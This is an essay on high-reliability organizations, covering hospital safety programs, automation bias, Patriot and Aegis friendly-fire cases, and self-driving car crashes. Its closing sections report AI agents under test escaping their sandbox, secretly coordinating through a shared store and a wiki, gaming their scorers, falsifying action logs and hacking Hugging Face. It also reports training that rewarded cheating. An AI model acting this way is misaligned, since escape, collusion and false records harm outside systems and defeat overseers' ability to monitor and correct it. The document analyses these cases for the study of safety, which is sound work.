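Checklists, briefings and reporting forms spread easily because a hospital can add them without taking power or money from anyone. The Truman program consisted mostly of meetings, surveys, walk-arounds and courses. None of its listed components changed how the hospital promoted people, who controlled its budget, or who could stop an operation.

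Even a good checklist can leave much of the risk in place. The Joint Commission introduced a three-step protocol to prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body. Staff verify the patient and the procedure, mark the site, and pause to check again just before they begin. Chassin and Loeb say that such operations continue partly because mistakes can happen well before these checks. In a project at eight hospitals and surgery centers, scheduling introduced some risk of this error in 39 percent of cases.

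Authority to stop work is much harder to copy. A hospital can announce that any employee may halt a procedure, but staff know what happens to colleagues who annoy a senior doctor. In a 2004 survey of nurses and pharmacists that Chassin and Loeb cite, 67 percent said they had tried to work out on their own whether a drug was safe rather than contact an intimidating prescriber. Ramanujam told Luce that his own research found nurses were more likely to stay silent if they thought their manager treated people unfairly. Stopping can also be dangerous. A team can safely pause before the first incision, but halting halfway through an operation may harm the patient.

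Promotion rules are hard to adopt for a different reason. The Navy could deny a submarine career to anyone who failed Rickover's training, but many doctors in American hospitals are not hospital employees. Chassin and Loeb want hospitals to make skill in improving safety a condition of career advancement, but that may influence a nurse or a manager much more than a surgeon who could take patients elsewhere.

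A hospital under financial pressure will perhaps cut spare staff and time first. Morales and colleagues (2025) found fewer injuries in facilities with more staff per patient, although the link disappeared once they accounted for each facility's size and complexity. When staff are short, nurses have little time to report near misses, and managers can do little about the reports they receive.

Some people running these programs recognize the risk of copying only the easy parts. *Managing Resistance to Change Along the Journey to High Reliability*, which draws on the VHA's program, warns that adoption without wider organizational change can be "superficial, scattered, and isolated".

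Some specialties have done much better than the hospitals around them. Ramanujam says anesthesiology has been ahead of the rest of medicine in reducing preventable harm. When friends ask how to keep a relative safe during a complicated operation, he tells them that the operation is probably the best-managed part, and that they should pay more attention to medicines and handwashing afterward. As in the Navy and PG&E, a reliable group works inside a parent institution that has not learned much from it.

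### How many years adoption takes

Reporting and survey scores can improve within about three years, as they did at Truman, but changing how people work every day seems to take much longer. *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives*, written in the sixth year of the VHA's national program, describes a continuing gap between the program's principles and practice. In 2024, the facilities that had started in 2019 scored 3.83 out of 5 on the survey that Morales and colleagues used, compared with 3.75 for those that started two or three years later.

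In 2013, Chassin and Loeb wrote that Cincinnati Children's Hospital had been working toward high reliability for more than a decade but had not, in their view, achieved it. The hospital planned to eliminate serious harm by 2015. Even training was slow at the Joint Commission, which had trained 35 percent of its staff in its own improvement methods five years after adopting them.

As a rough estimate from these cases, visible routines take three years to adopt, changes in everyday work take more than six, and changing a whole hospital takes well over ten. The last figure is a minimum, because nobody has documented a hospital that finished. A reluctant organization would probably take longer, since these organizations chose to try or had strong support from headquarters.

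Organizations can lose the practices much faster than they adopt them. One pediatric intensive care unit had given its caregivers unusual freedom to solve problems together instead of following a fixed protocol. After its leadership changed, the unit went back to a conventional medical hierarchy. Infant deaths, returns to intensive care and lengths of stay all increased. The new leaders may have made other changes that contributed. Still, a hospital that needs ten years to adopt these practices will probably change leaders at least once during that time.

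### What a convincing test would look like

Hospitals are better places to test high-reliability practices than refineries or submarines, because serious harm happens often enough to measure. At the children's hospitals' starting rate of 0.77 serious events per 10,000 patient-days, researchers would need about 1.6 million patient-days in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 32 percent reduction. A 300-bed hospital that is 80 percent full provides about 88,000 patient-days a year, so 19 such hospitals in each group would provide enough data in a year. Detecting a reduction half as large would take about 84 hospital-years in each group. Differences between hospitals would increase these requirements, perhaps several times over, but a system as large as the VHA could still run the test.

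The VHA came close to running such a test. It already planned to start its facilities in groups, so choosing their order at random would have created a randomized trial at little extra cost. The later groups would also have had to wait longer, because a gap of one or two years is too short to show much if everyday work takes more than six years to change.

Researchers would also need a measure of harm that does not depend on how willing staff are to report it. Trained reviewers could count injuries in a random sample of patient records without knowing which hospitals had adopted the practices. They would have to keep counting for years after adoption, including after the chief executive who started the program had left.

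The most useful study would separate the practices that are easy to adopt from those that are hard. One group of hospitals would get training, briefings and reporting forms. A second group would also get protected staffing, an independent technical authority, and a rule that nobody loses pay or promotion for stopping unsafe work. If only the second group improved, most existing programs would have been copying the wrong practices.

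## Organizations that operate autonomous weapons and vehicles

Hospital staff still do most of the work they need to be wary about, but in an army unit with an automated missile battery, or a company testing self-driving cars, a machine does most of the work and people watch it. The machine rarely fails, so the people watching it have few failures to learn from. They also get little practice at a job they may have to take over within seconds.

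John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the US Army's air and missile defenses for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) uses the term supervisory control for a job in which the operator sets goals, monitors the machine, and steps in when necessary. He thinks that people are very poor at this and that expecting them to do it reliably with a complex system is often unreasonable.

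### What happens to people who monitor automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine alternated.

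So the complacency arose when reliability was constant, whether high or low. It also depended on what else people had to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, appeared in people who had nothing to do but watch a clock.

Later research suggests that automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or proposes without checking it, is a broader problem than it first seemed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, notes that other researchers have found it in people with a single task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify. The study also describes a strict measure of the bias, which counts the cases in which somebody was right at first and then switched to the machine's wrong answer.

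*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Newer tools have not removed this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

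The results of *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) are more hopeful. The study surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and found them less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each cadet identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The members of the public had done the same task for an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

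Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its cadets carefully, and they took the survey nearly two years after the earlier study came out, when many more people had used AI. The survey is weak evidence of what an officer will do in the fourth hour of a quiet shift, because the typical cadet finished it in 12 minutes and complacency in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to appear.

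The 1993 result suggests a way to keep a missile battery's crew alert. An army cannot make the real battery less consistent, but it can train the crew on a less consistent simulator and include cases in which the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Two friendly aircraft

The Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorize each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it.

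One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, among many friendly aircraft, and early studies found that its rules could not handle ambiguous cases reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

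In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Experts still dispute how many Scuds it stopped. The Army nevertheless came home very confident in the system, and Hawley says it then used less experienced crews and trained them less. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, official guidance had made automatic the default mode by 2002.

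During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, dates the incident to March 24, though another account gives March 23. The Patriot system had misidentified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system, through which friendly aircraft identify themselves electronically, should have revealed the mistake but failed, as it had in many exercises. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved it.

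Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. On April 2, a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing several batteries, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile killed the pilot of a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Hawley thinks the missile locked on to the plane after searching for its target and finding nothing.

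These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. Some accounts report three incidents out of 12 because they include a case in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. Patriot did not fire in that case.

Patriot's record looks very different when measured against the number of friendly flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 coalition flights in the first 30 days. If each of the 60 Patriot batteries could have seen every flight, there were about 2.5 million opportunities for a mistake, and Patriot made fewer than one fatal mistake per million opportunities. The true number of opportunities was lower,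 but the board also put it in the millions.

Both figures are correct. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the warnings false, as with the alarms at the hypothetical plant. A crew about to fire needs to know the 18 percent figure. The Army had taught its crews to rely on the system, and its own investigators later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

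### Why the crews did not become experts

In 1992, Hawley had written a paper warning the Army what would probably go wrong if Patriot crews relied on the automatic mode. He based it on earlier research on automation and his own experience with the system. The people who developed Patriot and its training did not act on the warning. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

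Most evidence on drift comes from investigators who already know about the accident, so a warning written 11 years beforehand is unusually valuable. However, Hawley is describing his own foresight. He also concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors will occur much better than when or how often.

Training before the war concentrated on certifying crews quickly so they could join the rota. Instructors judged them on rote drills, which prepared them badly for the ambiguous cases that automation leaves to people. Routine personnel practices then reassigned crews just as they began to get good at the job. Hawley does not describe a group of veterans on the Patriot crews comparable to the carriers' chief petty officers.

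After 2003, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, put similar incidents into its training, and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that crews still moved on too soon. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the same kind of mistake.

The Army also recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the order on April 2, because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, no longer let the batteries fire without its permission, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft. It could also have kept crews from stopping ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, but there were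 no more of them to shoot down.

Hawley considers Patriot units clearly not HROs and doubts they could easily become them, for two reasons that also hinder other organizations trying to copy HROs. Crews find it hard to stay chronically wary, and several HROs had to create subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organizations. Patriot units would probably conflict with the Army's personnel system, because crews would need to stay in one job for years while their peers moved around and won promotion. Rickover could insist on something similar because he controlled who operated naval reactors, but nobody had that power over Patriot crews.

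According to Hawley, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody clearly defined the term. In practice, it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. The crew that shot down the Tornado met the requirement because a person approved the shot.

Scharre nevertheless thinks the people at the consoles limited the damage, because they could stop firing once they realized something was wrong. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles. He also argues that thousands of people are unlikely to make an identical mistake at once because people differ, whereas every copy of a program may. His argument about stopping is convincing. The argument about human variety is weaker for an army that has trained every crew to defer to the same machine, because the crews will then tend to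 make the same mistakes as the machine and each other.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis is a very similar system that can also find, track and fire at targets without human action. CSET compares the two systems to show how much an organization's rules and training affect automation bias. Because the technology is so similar, any difference in safety would seem to come from the organizations, and people who admire naval reliability might expect the Aegis crews to be closer to an HRO.

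But the software differs too. An Aegis crew can separately automate identity checks, classification, the removal of false tracks, and firing on threats that meet set conditions. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators can influence a decision. Having to choose what to automate probably makes a crew think harder about what the machine is doing, so some of the Navy's advantage may come from the system's design.

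The worst Aegis accident also makes it harder to see these crews as an HRO. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and decided to fire only four minutes after it appeared on radar.

The official investigation found that Aegis had given accurate data. Its altitude readings showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this. In both accounts, the crew went against correct information from Aegis, so the usual training against trusting machines too much (automation bias) would not have helped.

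Investigators blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack interpret ambiguous evidence as an attack. If they were right, the crew was wary of the enemy rather than of its own mistakes. Chronic wariness is simpler on a carrier's flight deck, where the cautious choice is nearly always to stop. A ship's crew may die if it holds fire and the aircraft is hostile, but it may kill hundreds of passengers if it fires, so expecting that something is wrong doesn't help it choose.

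One accident in 1988 cannot show what Aegis crews were like decades later, and the Navy had every reason to learn from it. But in December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier it was protecting. We can't judge whether two such mistakes 36 years apart are a good or bad record without knowing how often Aegis crews had to decide whether to fire and how many of those decisions were difficult.

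### Decisions made years before anyone operates the system

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) objects that both HRO research and normal accident theory concentrate on what happens after a military starts using a system, when engineers and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

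Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which officials write detailed requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it only near the end. He thinks this causes accidents in three ways. The contractor produces confusing displays because it has not watched operators at work. Nobody discovers how operators will really use the system. And testing reveals problems only when it is too late and too expensive to fix them.

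During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, a timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A Scud that Patriot failed to intercept then killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

Ding tests his theory on three accidents and one success:

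| Case | What happened | Earlier decision that Ding emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew thought a climbing airliner was descending | The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews shot down two friendly jets | The contractor left known identification problems for operators to manage |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died | Designers replaced mechanical controls with touch screens without consulting the Navy's human-factors experts |
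| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Planning software coped with 2,627 flights | Developers worked closely with users throughout |

In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully that the combat system later used on the Vincennes should display how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without that display, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves during combat. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes shootdown refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

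Another possible cause also involves the software. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American plane that was landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of the American plane, which really was descending. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have warned the crew about the change.

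During the Kabul evacuation, the Air Force's own software team, Kessel Run, fixed a serious fault within 12 hours by working directly with the people using the program. This case is weaker evidence because the operation lasted only 17 days and a failure would probably have diverted an aircraft rather than shot one down. Ding also has no count of systems that contractors built by the waterfall method and that never had a serious accident.

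Defenders of HRO research could reply that the most successful groups did control those early decisions. Rickover's office designed the reactors and trained the people who ran them, and SUBSAFE certifies a submarine before it goes to sea. Ding's criticism applies much better to imitators who copy only the operators' habits. The Patriot crews could have adopted all five HRO processes and still had an unreliable way to recognize friendly aircraft.

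His remedy may also weaken operators' knowledge of their machines, which HROs depend on. Developers who revise software frequently in response to users can remove hazards sooner, but operators then have to keep relearning the machine. Boeing added software to its 737 Max airliner to help keep it stable and did not explain the change well to pilots. CSET reports that pilots did not respond to the software's malfunctions as Boeing had assumed they would. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

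### When there is hardly an operator at all

In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research questions whether even very wary operators can make fully autonomous weapons safe. It points out that such weapons would work largely apart from the people responsible for them. A "culture of reliability" among those people may not be enough, because they often cannot see what the weapon is doing or correct it in time.

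War makes high-reliability practices harder to adopt. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator monitor a weapon and shut it down. Predictable weapons are safer for friendly troops but easier for an enemy to counter, and the enemy will also jam, deceive or hack them. UNIDIR adds that software that learns from data can be opaque even to the people who run it, and that a human supervisor with a poor understanding of what the machine is doing is not a dependable backup.

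This is a strong argument against relying on operators, but organizational culture still matters because people decide what tests a weapon must pass, where to use it, and when to withdraw it. The people who most need to be wary are then designers, testers and commanders, who have more time to think than a Patriot crew with one minute. They are also under much more direct pressure from budgets and delivery dates, so they are likely to clash with the parent institution sooner.

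### A test driver in Tempe

Companies that sell partly automated cars have much less control over drivers than an army has over its operators, because they sell to almost anyone with a license. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. CSET reports that US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software to add more warnings. Drivers could ignore the text explaining the changes, and in April 2024 regulators began investigating whether the recall had worked.

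A company testing self-driving cars can choose, train and supervise its drivers, but Uber did this badly. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, but never to pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied on the driver to intervene, but the driver had been looking at her phone.

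The board named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It had cameras on the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Its self-driving division had no safety manager. A second person might not have watched the road either, but would have made it much harder for the operator to spend the drive looking at a phone.

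Uber did have at least one wary employee. A few days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the program, emailed executives that the cars were having too many collisions and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He could see the danger but could not stop the testing, much as the engineers at Thiokol could not stop the launch. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. As with the Patriot officer, most of the personal blame fell on someone the organization had put in a nearly impossible job.

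### A driverless car in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could not blame a driver for its robotaxi's accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, because the robotaxi had none. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, as its rules required, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, so this accident, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, came partly from software following a sensible rule in the wrong situation.

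Cruise's conduct the next day did it more damage. Many employees already knew about the dragging when the company met regulators. Its representatives tried to show the regulators the full video but did not mention the dragging, and some officials may not have seen it because of a poor internet connection. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

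The law firm did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators. But La Porte's claim that reliable organizations need well-informed outsiders depends on those outsiders learning the important facts. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with failure in a sense, because they worked hard to correct false media reports that their car had caused the original collision. Their worry about the company's reputation made them less open about what the regulators most needed to know.

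### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxi companies have dealt with the problem of the bored test driver in different ways. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, with much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. When its software cannot interpret a situation, a remote worker can answer questions about it, but the software keeps driving.

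The remote arrangement may keep people more alert. Suppose a car needs help once in 1,000 hours. Someone who sits in one car for 2,000 hours a year will see two such events, while someone who looks after 50 cars will see 100, which is enough to stay in practice. But this works only when the software recognizes that it needs help. A remote worker who waits for questions could not have saved Herzberg, because the software in the car that hit her did not register an emergency until it was too late. A company without drivers has to depend on its designers and testers to guard against sudden dangers.

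Federal regulators require autonomous vehicle companies to report certain crashes, so outsiders get some information without depending on a company's goodwill. But they learn little from these reports about near misses or whether anyone inside the company has the authority to take cars off the road.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. Much of the military's AI falls outside those reviews because it recommends targets instead of firing at them. The Maven Smart System, for example, combines data from many sources to help officers find targets. Kahn and colleagues say that a 20-person Army unit using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more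 than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

That is a great gain in efficiency, but many of those 2,000 people must also have been able to notice mistakes. The 20 who remain have to judge far more of the machine's output, with less time for each item. If they check only what looks odd, they will miss the errors that look plausible, which Kahn and colleagues consider typical of current AI.

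*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that opaque or brittle weapons are a design problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once troops have the weapon. This agrees with Ding about where the important decisions occur. But certification before the contract cannot cover software that is written or revised later, so certifiers would have to review the weapon again after every significant change, as SUBSAFE's do when someone opens a certified system.

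Certification would also require experienced testers who do not answer to the program's managers. The Pentagon has an office that independently assesses how major weapons perform in realistic tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, saying some of its work was redundant.

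## AI companies: wariness and safety teams under commercial pressure

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May, but the tests continued. Since the break-in, OpenAI has been much more willing to stop work. But the people responsible for safety there, and at its rival Anthropic, have far less protection from their employers than the Navy's reactor office has.

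### Whether an AI company could be an HRO

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) argued that in high-risk work, an AI system and the human organization around it must together function as a high-reliability organization. He proposed building some of the organization's wariness into the AI. The AI should look for anomalies and near misses in its own behavior, combine several models so that one model's error does less damage, and send problems to whoever knows most about them. It should also monitor the staff for complacency and overconfidence, and be able to halt operations when it detects them.

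That last idea depends on the AI being trustworthy. In OpenAI's tests, the agents were the hazard, and some falsified the record of what they had done.

Dietterich's most useful advice is to avoid using AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. When police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events, they caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, which made up 91 percent of all alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could handle this by having someone check every alarm carefully, but an officer could not do that if their body camera raised the alarm while they were facing a person who may be armed. AI companies will find this advice hard to follow because it sometimes means giving up a product.

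Some people who are very worried about advanced AI doubt that its makers could change in time. Hospitals have spent more than ten years trying to become HROs and still haven't finished, while AI companies release new models every few months. The companies' staff also have to share the worry. Researchers who think a rule exists only to protect the company will do the minimum or find a way around it. If the company pauses their work, they can take what they know to a competitor. Even a manager who sees the danger may put off a pause, because it leaves many people idle and worried about their jobs.

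AI safety researchers also disagree about whether reliability engineering would work for AI, and they argued about it again in early 2026. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) describes the field as a combination of statistics, near-miss investigation, failure analysis and maintenance planning, which its writer had used in oil refining and chemicals. Skeptics point out that engineers who build a spacecraft sensor know exactly what it has to do and understand it well enough to predict its test results. Nobody can write such a specification for an agent valued for doing things its makers never thought of. Testing also helps less if the agent will later work in conditions very different from those of the tests.

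Others reply that engineers only need to specify what must never happen, and can then put several independent barriers around the agent. Skeptics answer that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent good at finding loopholes will follow even a simple rule such as "obey the law".

The July break-in gives some support to the people who favor barriers. Nobody could have listed everything the agents would try, but engineers can specify which other computers a test machine may reach and give each test its own login. OpenAI's agents had been sharing a login. But the agents also used previously unknown software flaws, so no single barrier would have been enough.

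### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's products.

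Investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed much of what the agents did. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It seems they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

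OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for each other | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Probed the internal network | Responders traced an alarm to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
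| July 4–5 | Overloaded the software store, which they had already taken over | Took the store offline, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alarm, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

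The decision to stop came 55 days after the first forbidden internet access. The break-in came two weeks after the June 27 alarm. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

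Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to the company that it had let its tests continue after both the June 27 and the July 5 alarms. His criticism is fair about June, but in July OpenAI shut down the software store and repaired it before testing resumed.

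The June decision is understandable, since signs of hacking probably looked like part of the hacking test the agents were taking. But stopping a test loses little time. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after another incident. Stopping a test for one day at each alarm would be worthwhile if it could prevent a pause like that and at least one alarm in 11 was real. This counts only OpenAI's lost time, not the harm to Hugging Face.

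The July repair was a different kind of mistake. OpenAI found and fixed the weakness the agents had used to take over the store, then went back to work, much as NASA's engineers had changed how technicians applied the putty around the O-rings. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. Responders had known about the message board since June, but the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not realize that it existed or why it mattered. If they had, they might also have asked why hundreds of supposedly separate agents were working together.

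OpenAI's training records also contained many near misses. When the company reviewed the records, it found that its models had cheated more and more during the training runs that led to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. A chronically wary organization would have studied such cases before anyone was harmed, though OpenAI says its methods for finding them have since improved.

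The records were not entirely reliable. Agents researched how to alter the logs of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the logs they evaluated. Promising not to punish honest reports may work with people, but a company cannot count on it with an agent whose training rewarded getting away with cheating.

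### What outsiders could check

The outside investigators could not examine why people at OpenAI let the tests go on, which is the most important question here. OpenAI limited their study to the period from June 26 to July 13. Its earlier incidents, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The three investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, though they say they noted every important removal.

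The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who can examine an accident only by invitation will always have this worry. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and says these investigations could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access.

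There may have been another early warning. Fortune (2026) describes a report about AI agents that had been using a German wiki as a message board. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The visits are weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew, but if the researchers are right, people there had recognized the problem and dealt with it quietly, and the company missed a chance to learn from it.

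OpenAI replied that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. This does not rule out many smaller incidents. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Casar also asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He said OpenAI had not answered.

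Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving three organizations at the end of July, about three months after the first one in April.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger thezvi. The letter is a good example of what Weick and his colleagues meant by simplifying an interpretation. A badly configured test explains how an agent reached a real company's systems but not why it attacked them, and a company that accepts misconfiguration as the explanation may stop looking for the reason for the attack.

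### The pauses

By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in. In August, it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

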